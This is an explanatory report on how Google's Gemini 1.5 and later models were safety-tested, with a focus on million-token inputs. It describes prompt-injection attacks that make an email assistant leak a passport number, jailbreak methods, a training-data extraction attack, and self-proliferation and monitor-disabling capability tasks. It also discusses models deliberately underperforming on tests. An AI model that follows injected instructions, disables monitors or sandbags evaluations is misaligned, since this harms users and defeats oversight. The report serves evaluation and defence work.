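# Safety evaluation of Gemini 1.5 and the problem of million-token inputs

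## Gemini 1.5, the million-token context window and what safety evaluators test

Gemini 1.5 is a family of large language models that Google DeepMind released in 2024. The two main models are Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller, faster Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both accept text, images, audio, video and computer code, in inputs of up to a million tokens. A token is the small unit of text that a language model processes, about three quarters of an English word. The previous generation, Gemini 1.0, accepted up to 32,000 tokens, which a person can read in about an hour and a half. Reading a million tokens would take the same person more than a working week. Safety evaluators, who study how a model behaves before and after its public release, therefore have to test it on inputs that they can't realistically read.

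### The models and their dates

Google previewed Gemini 1.5 Pro on 15 February 2024. In *Our next-generation model*, chief executives Sundar Pichai of Google and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind offered the million-token version to a limited group of developers and business customers, and promised a 128,000-token version for the wider release. They wrote that Google had carried out extensive content safety evaluations and was still developing further tests for the model's long-input abilities. The first outside users therefore had the million-token window, which Google labelled experimental, before all of its safety tests were ready.

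The size of the jump in context length seems to have surprised the team that built Gemini 1.5. *What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024) reports that the team had planned for 128,000 tokens and that Nikolay Savinov, one of its research leads, suggested a million as an ambitious target. Internal tests then reached ten million.

A technical report accompanied the preview, and the version that researchers usually cite followed in March. On 14 May, Google launched Flash and an improved Pro in preview in more than 200 countries and territories, and opened a waiting list for a version of Pro with a two-million-token window (Velloso and Woodward, *Gemini 1.5 Pro updates, 1.5 Flash debut and 2 new Gemma models*, 2024). Three days later, Google DeepMind published the Frontier Safety Framework, its plan for noticing when a model nears a dangerous level of ability. *Introducing the Frontier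 Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented the plan as preparation for risks beyond those that existing models could pose. Google also published an updated technical report that month, covering both Pro and Flash. By 27 June, any developer could use the two-million-token window (9to5Google, *Gemini 1.5 Pro now offers a 2M token context window for devs*, 2024).

Google trained Gemini 1.5 Flash partly by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, in this case Pro. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *The Gemini 1.5 Report*, noticed that the two models scored almost the same on a hard long-input retrieval test, and concluded that whatever produces the ability doesn't depend on model size. If so, evaluators can't assume that only the largest and most closely watched models will handle very long inputs.

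### Tokens, windows and reading time

A token can be a single character or a whole short word, and longer words split into several tokens. Google's developer guide *Understand and count tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters per token, or 60 to 80 English words per 100 tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. The developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any files the user has attached, and the question must all fit inside it.

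*The AI detective* (Wong, 2024) equates the two-million-token window with about 1.5 million words, or 5,000 pages, so a million tokens is about 750,000 words. Google's *Long context*, another developer guide, compares that amount to eight English novels of average length, or 50,000 lines of code.

Reading a 750,000-word input at 250 words a minute takes 50 hours. An evaluator's suite of 1,000 such inputs would take 50,000 hours to read, or 25 years for one person working roughly 2,000 hours a year.

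The reading speed in this calculation is realistic, perhaps slightly generous. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. Scanning a text for particular words is faster, and the reading researcher Ronald Carver, whose work Brysbaert reviews, put it at 650 words a minute.

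| Reading speed | One million-token input | 1,000 such inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 175 words a minute (slow end for most adults) | 71 hours | 36 working years |
| 238 (average) | 53 hours | 26 working years |
| 250 (round figure) | 50 hours | 25 working years |
| 300 (fast end for most adults) | 42 hours | 21 working years |
| 650 (scanning for known words) | 19 hours | 10 working years |

Even scanning the text would take a decade of work, and it only helps a tester who already knows which words to look for. Text takes the longest to review, though. By Pichai and Hassabis's figures, a million tokens hold about 11 hours of audio or one hour of video, so one person could watch 1,000 million-token videos in half a working year.

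Evaluators, however, rarely need to read an input they built themselves. Someone who inserts one paragraph into a published novel and asks one question knows what the input contains, and the answer may be only a few lines long. The 50 hours of reading matter when nobody on the testing side knows the contents, as with a customer's document archive or the accumulated log of an AI system that has been working on a task for days. They also matter when judging the answer depends on knowing the input. The Decoder made this point about early praise for the model's summaries. Its article *Don't get too excited about Google Gemini Pro 1.5's giant context window* argued that checking a summary takes excellent knowledge of the source, and that most reviewers had only tried out the feature.

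The maximum output length has since grown as well. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in autumn 2026, still has a window of a million tokens (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*). But it can write up to 1,048,576 tokens in one response, while earlier Gemini models stopped at about 64,000. 杨 (2026) reports on the Chinese news site DoNews, in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, that input, reasoning and answer share the window. The full output length is therefore available only when the input is short. Even testers who know the whole input may now face an output too long to read.

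### What a recall test measures

Developers usually demonstrate a long window with the needle-in-a-haystack test, which measures recall. The tester inserts one fact or statement (the needle) at a chosen depth in a long stretch of unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model to retrieve it. The tester then repeats this at many input lengths and depths and averages the scores. Pichai and Hassabis reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro found the needle 99% of the time in inputs of up to a million tokens. In a harder version, Google's testers planted up to 100 needles at once, and average recall fell to between 60% and 70%, according to The Decoder's reading of Google's chart. Google warns developers that the 99% figure holds for a single needle and that accuracy drops when they need to retrieve several.

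A high score on this test shows that text anywhere in the window can influence the answer, but very little about what the model will do with that text. In a recall test, the tester asks for the needle, but safety evaluators worry about cases where nobody asks for it. For example, a user might want a summary of a contract archive in which page 1,900 contains an instruction to email the whole archive to a stranger. The model should carry on summarising, but a perfect recall score doesn't show whether it would do that or send the email.

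Good recall may even make a model less safe, since a model that overlooks a buried instruction can't follow it. But a model with poor recall might lose track of the developer's safety rules if they appear half a million tokens earlier. It isn't obvious in advance which effect is larger, and we can't determine that from a recall score.

Safety tests are also scored differently from recall tests. A program can check whether a recall answer contains the planted fact. A response to a harmful request might be a refusal, a partial answer, or a warning followed by full instructions, and somebody has to decide which of these count as safe. By May 2024, the ordinary recall test was also becoming less useful as a measure of ability. Mowshowitz called it highly saturated, meaning that the best models scored so close to the maximum that the test could hardly distinguish them.

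### The vocabulary of safety testing

In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model behave badly. Two of the things they look for, jailbreaks and prompt injections, are easy to confuse. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its safety training should have made it refuse, and the attacker is normally the user. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in a document, web page or email that the model is processing, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. Long context windows create more opportunities for prompt injection, because a user who uploads 5,000 pages has probably not read them.

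A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, whether or not it normally would. A model that refuses to write an attack on a computer network may still be able to write one, so testers have to draw out its best performance before they can conclude anything from a failure. A model might also recognise the test and do badly on purpose. The assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on that possibility.

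The most common measure of ordinary behaviour is the refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines. It is hard to interpret without knowing what the requests were. Refusing 95% of harmful requests is good, but refusing 20% of harmless ones makes the product irritating. With long inputs, a model may also lose track of the request and ramble about the surrounding text. Such a response neither refuses nor helps, so it lowers the refusal rate without making anyone less safe.

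Two more rates describe detectors, the tools or people that sort harmful cases from harmless ones. The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that a detector misses, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 million-token inputs are harmful, and a detector has a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 5%. It catches 18 of the harmful inputs, misses two, and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 harmless ones. If the inputs were short prompts, a person could review those 49 false alarms in a morning. Reading 49 million-token inputs in full, at 50 hours each, takes 2,450 hours, well over a working year. A false positive rate that is tolerable for short inputs can therefore make a detector close to useless for long ones, unless it also identifies the passage that triggered the flag.

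### Three questions inside one

Whether long inputs make a model less safe is really several questions, and they call for different experiments.

To test whether length itself changes a model's behaviour, a tester keeps the request fixed, adds harmless text that only makes the input longer, and compares refusal rates at, say, 1,000 and 500,000 tokens. This padding has to be neutral because models learn from what is in the window, sometimes a great deal. Given a grammar manual and other materials for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate into it about as well as a person using the same materials, according to Pichai and Hassabis. Google also tells developers that hundreds or thousands of worked examples in the input can have roughly the same effect as extra training. An input full of examples of bad behaviour might therefore affect a model strongly,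 but the examples would cause the change, and the length would only make room for them. To separate the two effects, a tester needs a padded control of the same length.

A planted-passage test checks whether harmful material buried in a long input affects what the model does. The layout is the same as in the needle test, with the tester keeping the length fixed and moving a harmful passage around inside the input, but the score depends on the model's behaviour. Position probably matters, since language models tend to miss details in the middle of a text. The Decoder's reviewer ran into this even with quite short inputs. This makes a good result hard to interpret, because a model that ignores a malicious instruction at the halfway point may have recognised it and declined to follow it, or may have missed it. One way to tell is to run a recall test on the same passage. If the model can quote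 the instruction when asked, it probably didn't miss it. If it can't, the good behaviour may disappear in the next model, which will have better recall.

*Can an evaluator tell that either has happened?* People can't read inputs this long, so evaluators use substitutes, chiefly a grader (a language model prompted to judge an input or another model's answer) or an activation probe (a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text). Testers can check a substitute by running it on long inputs whose correct labels they already know and measuring how its false positive and false negative rates change with length. But a grader has its own context window and may fail on the same passages as the model being tested. If it misses the passage that led to a harmful response, the evaluator records the response as safe. A low rate of recorded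 harm on million-token inputs is therefore not enough to show that the model behaved well, because the grader may have missed the harm.

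## What Google reported about content-policy testing and red-teaming

Google used automatic classifiers, not human raters, to count how often Gemini 1.5 broke its content rules, according to Mowshowitz's *The Gemini 1.5 Report*, which goes through the safety chapter of Google's May 2024 technical report section by section. Mowshowitz describes how Google organised its testing in fair detail but gives much less on what the tests found, and he includes one sentence on the safety test for long inputs.

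### Eight steps from impact assessment to handover

By Mowshowitz's account, a Gemini model went through eight steps:

1. Google assesses the model's potential impact.
2. It sets policies, which cover what the model must not produce, and "desiderata", which cover what it should do.
3. It trains the model for safety. Staff filter and tag the training data, then use supervised fine-tuning (the model imitates good example answers) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (the model learns to give answers that people prefer).
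4. Red teams attack the model.
5. Outside groups evaluate it.
6. A separate department inside Google runs "assurance evaluations" on test data that it keeps from the developers.
7. The Responsibility and Safety Council, a panel of senior Google DeepMind experts, reviews the model.
8. Google hands the model over to its product teams.

Mowshowitz thought these steps were sensible, but he wanted developers to first predict what a model will be able to do, before assessing its impact. If the model then far exceeded the prediction, that would be a warning. Gemini 1.5 would have been a good case for this, since its context window turned out far longer than its builders had planned. He also noted that the process had no monitoring during training, which he considered mostly an efficiency issue for now but a more serious gap later.

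*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning behind the sixth step. In this April 2024 paper, Google DeepMind staff describe the company's approach, using Gemini Ultra, the largest model of the previous generation, as their example. Developers run their own safety tests repeatedly during training to see whether the latest version has improved. The scores can become misleading because test prompts leak into the training data or because developers keep adjusting the model until it does well on those particular prompts. The second problem is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. Assurance evaluations use prompts the developers have never seen, so a model that has merely learned the development tests should do worse on them.

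Fixed prompts also become outdated, so Google DeepMind had human testers converse with Gemini Ultra and adapt their approach to its replies. The testers found weaknesses specific to that model.

### Seven forbidden categories and two aims

The policies for Gemini 1.5 forbade seven kinds of content, as Mowshowitz lists them:

- child sexual abuse and exploitation
- personal information that could lead to harm, such as Social Security numbers
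- hate speech
- dangerous or malicious content, including the promotion of self-harm and instructions for harmful activities
- harassment
- sexually explicit content
- medical advice that runs contrary to scientific or medical consensus

Google wanted the model to help the user, and to refuse only if no possible response would serve the user's goals without breaking a policy. Any refusal should be neutral in tone and assume nothing about the user's intent. Mowshowitz found the policies tolerable but blunt, because they did not distinguish content that nobody should get from adult content that an adult has asked for. In his own use, Gemini also refused without giving a reason.

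Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on later models, has six policy categories. Personal information is no longer one of them, although Google still says its policies should keep the model from revealing it. The second aim became "assume good intent".

Both aims matter because a model can get a perfect score on all the forbidden categories by refusing everything. To check for this, Google wrote questions that look risky but have a safe, useful answer. Users preferred Gemini 1.5's answers to those of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but Mowshowitz pointed out that a better model would win that comparison anyway. A more informative test mixed questions that can be answered from an image with questions that can't, such as a stranger's level of education, which Google wants the model to refuse. Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusals rose by 7% on the unanswerable questions and by 60% on the answerable ones,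 where refusing is a mistake.

Google said the Gemini 2.0 models were substantially safer than the 1.5 models but refused too many harmless requests. From Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 2.0 Flash, violations in English text fell by 12.7%, and the score for helpfulness and following instructions fell by 13.2%. From 1.5 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Flash, violations fell by 8.2% and the score rose by 13.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about a third of 2.0 Flash's safety gain but was much more useful, which is probably a good trade if the extra violations are as mild as Google reports.

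### What a classifier error does to a violation count

Weidinger and colleagues write that Google used classifiers to emulate the judgements of human raters because its teams needed to keep up with the scale and pace of testing. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) calls such tools "autoraters" and gives much the same reason. Mowshowitz considered the practice mostly fine as long as people check samples regularly. He worried that if the graders made any systematic error, training would push the model towards whatever they miss.

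An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and 200 of them break a policy. A classifier misses 20% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers, so it flags 258 answers: 160 violations and 98 false alarms. Developers then train a new version that breaks the policy in only 100 of 10,000 answers. The classifier now flags 179 answers: 80 violations and 99 false alarms.

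In this case the classifier gets both totals wrong but still shows the correct direction of change. If its error rates stay the same, the reported change equals the real change multiplied by one minus the sum of its false-positive and false-negative rates, here 0.79. This is a fair argument for publishing changes between models instead of raw violation rates, as Google has mostly done since.

But suppose training doesn't reduce the violations and only changes their style, so that the classifier misses 60% of them. It then catches 80 of the 200 violations and adds 98 false alarms, for a reported total of 178. Nobody could distinguish this from the real improvement by the score alone.

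Held-out prompts stop a model from learning the test questions, but they don't solve this problem. If the developers and the assurance team use classifiers with the same blind spot, both will record the same improvement. Weidinger and colleagues report that the teams evaluating Gemini used automatic grading for both kinds of test, but don't say whether the classifiers were the same. In training Gemini 2.5, Google also used a "critic", a language model that grades answers against written rules and whose grades feed directly into the training reward. This strongly rewards the model for satisfying the critic, and the risk is larger the more the critic resembles the grader used in later tests.

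For Gemini 2.5, Google says that human reviewers checked the content its automatic evaluation had flagged and found that the apparent regressions were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. This check can't uncover violations that the evaluation missed. Finding those requires someone to read a sample of the answers that passed.

Long inputs probably make both kinds of error more common, because whether an answer is acceptable can depend on what the user supplied. If a manager uploads the company's personnel files and asks for an employee's identity number, the model should provide it. Giving out the same number from the training data would be a serious leak. A classifier that reads only the answer can't distinguish the two cases, and one that also reads the input has to process all 750,000 words of it.

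### Jailbreaks at three levels of access

Google tested Gemini 1.5 against jailbreaks by attackers with different amounts of access. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the replies. A grey-box attacker also sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, so they can tell whether a failed attempt came close. A white-box attacker can inspect a model's internals, but in this test that model was Gemini 1.0 Nano, a small relative of Gemini 1.5. Presumably Google wanted to develop attacks on Nano and see whether they also worked on Gemini 1.5. Such attacks are a realistic threat, but a weaker one than attacks by someone with access to the internals of Gemini 1.5 itself.

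Mowshowitz agreed that the new models resisted attacks better than the old ones. He thought only one of the improvements was meaningful, a figure of 51% that he didn't link to a particular attack, and that even this was far from enough to stop a determined opponent. He accepted that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash were Google's safest models in the sense that ordinary users would find it harder to get forbidden answers from them. But he considered 1.5 Pro the least safe so far when used by Pliny the Prompter, a well-known jailbreaker, because Pliny could still break it within an hour and would then have a more capable model.

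A year later Google published figures for a different kind of attack. In automated red-teaming, one set of Gemini models writes attack prompts in ordinary language, a second set scores the replies, and the attacking models use the scores to improve. The method produces thousands of useful examples an hour.

| Violations found | 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
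| Dangerous content | 38.3% | 43.5% | 25.2% | 26.9% | 24.3% |
| Helpfulness | 9.5% | 8.9% | 8.1% | 6.6% | 6.1% |

The attackers are rewarded for finding failures, so these percentages are far higher than what an ordinary user would see. They are still the clearest numbers Google has given on how well Gemini 1.5 resisted attacks, and they suggest that the larger model was easier to push into producing dangerous content. However, the attackers, judges and targets are all Gemini models, so if Gemini models don't recognise some kind of answer as harmful, the attackers may not look for it and the judges may not count it.

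### Prompt injection

Gemini can read a user's email, so an attacker could hide instructions in a message and use them to steal information from the inbox. Google's testers tried such attacks using Gemini 1.0 Ultra, handwritten templates and a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most successful attempts and varies them. Mowshowitz called the results "not reassuring" and concluded that both Gemini 1.5 models were highly vulnerable. He assumed their competitors were too. He gave Google credit for publishing the result and admitting that it had a lot of work left.

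Google's report on Gemini 2.5 makes it possible to put numbers on that vulnerability. In its test, a user has been discussing private matters with an assistant that can read and send email. The attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, the user asks for a summary, and the attack succeeds if the assistant quietly emails the user's passport number to the attacker. Google tried three automated methods of writing the hidden instructions and scored each method's best attempt on 500 invented conversations that the method had not seen. It published the success rates for the newer models along with the change since Gemini 1.5, and subtracting the change gives the rates for Gemini 1.5. (These are for the 002 versions, later updates of the models in the May 2024 report.)

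| How the method searches for an attack | 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly persuasive wording, guided by the model's probabilities | 96.2% | 40.8% | 98.2% | 61.4% |
| Random text added to a plain request | 84.4% | 4.2% | 99.4% | 63.8% |
| Role-play and other invented scenarios, without access to probabilities | 82.2% | 53.6% | 87.8% | 30.8% |

A single prewritten email could extract the passport number from Gemini 1.5 Pro in 497 of the 500 conversations. Google DeepMind (2025) called Gemini 2.5 its most secure model family to date, and the table supports that. Google credits the improvement to training on examples of such attacks, but two of the three methods still succeeded against 2.5 Pro more than 60% of the time.

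More capable models aren't necessarily safer against these attacks. Gemini 2.0 Flash came between the two generations in the table, and the role-play method succeeded against it 98.4% of the time, 16.2 points more often than against 1.5 Flash. Google attributes this to more capable models also being better at following creative scenarios, including an attacker's. It suspects that the small 2.0 Flash-Lite did better on some attacks because it was less capable, not because it was better defended. It is similarly hard to tell whether a model that behaves well on a planted passage is well defended or just less capable.

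The scenario consists of a conversation and an email, and Google gives no results for hidden instructions at different depths in a long archive. We therefore can't infer from the rates whether an instruction on page 1,900 of a contract archive is more or less dangerous than one in a single message.

### Memorised training data

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word, which is a problem if the passages are private or copyrighted. Google tested Gemini 1.5 with an attack that Milad Nasr and colleagues published in 2023. The attack fills the model's context with repetitive text, which sometimes makes the model stop behaving like an assistant and produce unrelated output. According to Mowshowitz, the attack obtained training data about 0.17% of the time, and most of it was generic and harmless.

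Google repeated the test on the Gemini 2 models and described how it works. Testers send 3,750 prompts, 30 for each of 125 characters. They check whether the model diverges, or goes off course, and if so, whether its output matches the training data. Gemini 2.5 diverged about 59% of the time, and roughly 0.2% of the diverged outputs contained memorised text, often standard code or web content.

A rate of 0.2% among about 2,200 diverged outputs is four or five cases. The 0.17% for Gemini 1.5 would be about six cases if it is a share of all 3,750 prompts, and fewer if it is a share of only the diverged outputs. With so few cases, chance alone could halve or double the rate, so the difference between 0.17% and 0.2% is too small to support any conclusion.

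This is the only attack in Mowshowitz's account where input length is part of the method. Google noted that longer context windows make it more likely to work. Mowshowitz replied that they should also make it too expensive to be worthwhile. He may well be right about attackers who want large amounts of ordinary web text. An attacker after one valuable secret would pay more, but the method produces mostly boilerplate, so it seems a poor way to find one.

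In a second test, Google checks for memorisation without attacking the model. It gives the model 50 tokens from each of more than 700,000 training documents and checks whether the model continues with the next 50, either exactly or with small differences. The Gemini 2 models did this much less often than earlier models, and Google found no personal information in the memorised text. The inputs are only 50 tokens long, so the test does not measure what a model might reproduce when its context window is full.

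### The long-context safety test

When Google previewed the million-token window in February 2024, it was still developing safety tests for long inputs. By May it had run at least one. Mowshowitz says only that he "was not impressed with the representativeness of their long context test". He doesn't give the test's design, input lengths or score, or explain what a representative test would have included.

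The objection is hard to assess without knowing the test's design. Google may, for example, have added padding to a harmful request or planted a harmful passage in a harmless document, and it may have used a handful of subjects or hundreds. The test could be unrepresentative if the testers used novels while real users upload contracts and code, or if the testers didn't disguise their instructions as real attackers do. Mowshowitz's sentence is evidence that an attentive reader found the test narrow, but not that Gemini 1.5 behaved well or badly on long inputs.

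In its section on identifying risks, Google mentioned long context windows but mostly concluded that the risks had not changed. Mowshowitz agreed and wasn't very worried about the underlying risk. He thought Gemini was already too restrictive and that a model of that ability could do little harm.

The safety chapter of the Gemini 2.5 report doesn't give results by input length. The only hint that length changes the model's behaviour comes from the report's discussion of the video game Pokémon Blue. An independent developer, Joel Zhang, had set up Gemini 2.5 Pro to play the game as an agent, a system that takes actions on its own over many steps. Google reports that once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google calls the observation anecdotal, and distinguishes between retrieving facts from a long input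 and reasoning over one in many steps. But if the model's planning can change at a tenth of its maximum input length, its refusals might change too, and testing refusals only on short prompts wouldn't detect this.

### "Where are the results?"

Mowshowitz wrote this question beside three of the eight steps: red-teaming, external evaluation and assurance evaluation. Google partly answered it later in the report, with findings from outside testers and from assurance tests of dangerous capabilities. But Mowshowitz's commentary gives no result for human red-teaming against the seven content policies, so his complaint still applies to that step, in which skilled people try hardest to make the model misbehave.

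Mowshowitz was still happy overall with what Google had done, and wrote that the testing process seemed robust given what was already known about similar models. He could do without some of the results because his confidence came mainly from experience with models of about the same ability, none of which had turned out to be very dangerous. That reasoning is weakest for long inputs. Mowshowitz himself said that Google was clearly ahead of its competitors on context window, so there was little experience with similar models to draw on.

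Weidinger and colleagues warn that published test prompts may end up in the training data of later models, which would make the test worthless. This is a good reason to keep the prompts secret, but it doesn't explain withholding violation rates, the number of prompts or the lengths of the inputs, none of which would help a model to pass. They also argue that developers should publish their evaluation methods so that other scientists can examine them. They list gaps in the field's safety tests, including those for images, audio and languages other than English, but they don't mention input length, although Google had announced the million-token window two months earlier.

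A year later, timing was also a problem. In February 2025 Google wrote that it regularly publishes technical reports and model cards, short documents that summarise how a model works and how it was tested. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available to users without a model card. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company had completed its assurance evaluations before release and that documentation would follow.

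The full report disclosed more about prompt injection and automated red-teaming than Mowshowitz described in its predecessor, but hardly more about assurance. Google wrote that the Gemini 2.5 models broke content policies less often than the 1.5 and 2.0 families for most types of input, that image inputs did relatively worse, and that violations were slightly more frequent when the model's reasoning was visible. It gave no rates, explaining that it keeps updating its test prompts, which makes strict comparisons difficult. That does make it hard to compare generations, but Google could still have published the current rate.

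Google has kept to this format. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives automated scores only as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, such as a 10.4% fall in violations for text and a 3.1% rise for images. It also says that human red-teaming found similar or improved performance on the content policies, but gives no numbers. The card lists jailbreaks and possible degradation in multi-turn conversations as the model's main risks. Such degradation is at least partly a matter of length, and Gemini 3 Pro accepts a million tokens, but the card reports no safety result for any particular input length. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, a model card updated in August 2026, again reports automated evaluations as percentage changes. Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon has a separate section on how severe and reliable jailbreaks are, divided between cybersecurity and chemical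 and biological harm.

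## Dangerous-capability tests and outside testers

Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 56% of the steps in Google's tests of self-proliferation, the ability to acquire resources and run copies of itself, but it didn't complete any task from start to finish. According to *The Gemini 1.5 Report*, Google found nothing worrying when it tested the model's offensive cyber-security skills, its ability to find flaws in code, and its knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the results on persuasion were mixed. Outside groups also tested the model, but Google didn't name them, and its own staff rated how serious the groups' findings were.

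### What the model had to do

*Dangerous Capability Evals* (Phuong, 2024), a talk about Google DeepMind's test suite, gave examples of its self-proliferation tasks. The model works as an agent with a text-only web browser. It might have to build a product that people would pay for, or edit a podcast so that a celebrity seems to ask for donations on its behalf. Related skills include setting up an email account and a Bitcoin address.

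The hacking tests were capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that people solve, mostly for fun or training, by exploiting deliberately planted security weaknesses. Google used three sets of varying realism and difficulty. Phuong said that very difficult challenges were still missing, and that no test in the suite was hard enough that passing it would justify drastic action. A model that fails easy tests is probably not dangerous yet, but passing them doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

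Google's earlier tests on Gemini 1.0 did not cover weapons knowledge because that part of the suite was still in development. A model's knowledge is only part of the risk. Phuong mentioned an OpenAI study in which two groups planned a biological attack, one of them with a language model. Experts judged that group's plan slightly better. This design measures how much the model helps a person, which a test of the model's knowledge can't measure.

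In the persuasion tests, people talked to the model while it tried to influence them. Gemini 1.5 Pro made solid progress on Charm Offensive, where the participant rates how good an impression the model made. It did worse than the older Gemini 1.0 Ultra on the other three tests: Web of Lies (maintaining a falsehood), Hidden Agenda (covert manipulation) and Money Talks (openly arguing for something against the person's interest). Mowshowitz wondered why the newer model didn't show more ability. Its safety training may have made it less willing to deceive people, in which case the scores partly measure reluctance. He also noted that Google's new Frontier Safety Framework had no threshold for persuasion, although Google was testing for it. By November 2025, harmful manipulation was one of the framework's four main risk areas, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework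 Report* (2025).

The Gemini 1.0 tests had also covered self-reasoning, which is whether a model can infer facts about itself and its situation and act on them. In Phuong's example, the model has to write an angry email containing a swear word, but a monitor blocks swear words. To succeed, it has to discover the monitor and disable it. The list of tests for Gemini 1.5 Pro that Mowshowitz quotes leaves out self-reasoning, but Phuong still counted it among the suite's four main categories in July 2024, so Google had apparently not abandoned it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists five tests of stealth and seven of situational awareness.

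### How milestone scoring works

A weak model nearly always fails a long task, and a score of zero doesn't show whether it made no progress or failed at the last step. In March 2024, Google DeepMind researchers led by Phuong published a method that divides each task into milestones that the model must complete in order. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) explains that testers start each run as if the model had already completed the earlier milestones, for instance by giving it a human-written solution to them. They estimate the model's chance of passing each milestone this way, then multiply these chances to estimate how often it would complete the whole task.

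A model can pass 56% of milestones and still complete no tasks. Suppose, for example, that a task has six milestones and the model has a 56% chance of passing each one, independently of the others. Its chance of passing all six in one attempt is 0.56 to the sixth power, or about 3%. A tester who ran the task ten times would have about a 73% chance of seeing no successes. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 96%.

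A 56% average could also mean that the model passes five of the six milestones 67.2% of the time and never passes the sixth. In that case it would never complete the task, however often it tried. Mowshowitz wrote that with enough attempts the results "could get interesting", which is only true if no milestone is impossible. He also seems to say that on some tasks the model passed every milestone when testers ran them separately. If so, those tasks had no impossible step.

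The 96% figure assumes that the model starts over after each failure. A real agent might keep its progress. If it has opened an email account and then fails to rent a server, it still has the account. With a 56% chance of success at each of six milestones, an agent that keeps its progress would need about 11 attempts at individual milestones, on average, to finish the task.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much this matters when a model has failed every test. If a model has a small chance *p* of passing each of *k* milestones and gets *B* tries, each at one milestone, its chance of passing them all is roughly *Bp*^*k* when each failure erases all progress and roughly (*Bp*)^*k*/*k*! when failures erase nothing. The second chance grows much faster with the number of tries.

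Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied their method to a published result for Gemini 1.0. On a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", both Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra failed all ten runs at every milestone, and Google DeepMind put the chance of completing the task in one attempt below 1 in 2,700. Testers would need roughly 10,000 complete runs without a success to support that bound directly, so using milestones greatly reduces the work. The researchers then calculated how many tries a model with this record could have while its chance of finishing stayed below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit was 185 tries if every failure sends the model back to the start, and 10 if it keeps its progress. Both numbers assume that the steps are no easier in real use than in the test.

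The milestone method also assumes a single route to the goal. Højmark and colleagues checked this on ten tasks using GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 100 complete runs per task and 100 runs per milestone. When they counted a complete run as a success only if it passed every milestone in order, the true success rate fell inside the method's 97.5% interval on nine of the ten tasks. When they counted any run with a correct final answer, the rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated the models. They chose highly sequential tasks, which should suit the method, so the error is probably larger on open-ended ones.

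Google DeepMind had a second method for milestones that a model never passes. The model proposes several next actions, ordered by how likely it was to produce them, and a human expert picks the first one that would help. The further down the list that action is, the more help the model needed. Phuong hoped this would measure progress more smoothly than pass or fail, and help predict when a model would succeed alone. Højmark and colleagues found that the method's estimates of success rates were far too low and had little relation to the actual rates. If the expert picks option *i*, the method assigns that step a probability of 1/(*i*(*i*+1)), which is one half even when the model's first choice is right. A model that made the right first choice at all 20 steps of a task would get an estimated success rate of about one in a million.

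Gemini 1.5 Pro's failure to complete any whole task depends on how many times Google let the model try, which Mowshowitz doesn't report, and on how much help the model had from its tools, but not on these estimates.

### The same model with better tools

Scores on most of Google DeepMind's dangerous-capability tests rose by 20% from Gemini 1.0 Ultra to Gemini 1.5 Pro, and scores on some of the persuasion measures rose by 10%, according to Phuong. The team then spent a few weeks on elicitation, trying to draw out better performance, and gained about another 30%, more than the new generation of the model had added.

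In June 2024, Google's own security researchers showed a much larger effect on finding code flaws. Glazunov and Brand (2024) used Meta's published test, in which a model has to find an input that makes a program misbehave. In Meta's version, the model sees the source code and must answer without first writing out any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand let the model reason over up to 16 steps, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. The table shows the scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro, where 1.00 is perfect.

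| Test and set-up | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, immediate answer | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Buffer overflow, with tools | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Advanced memory corruption, immediate answer | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Advanced memory corruption, with tools | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

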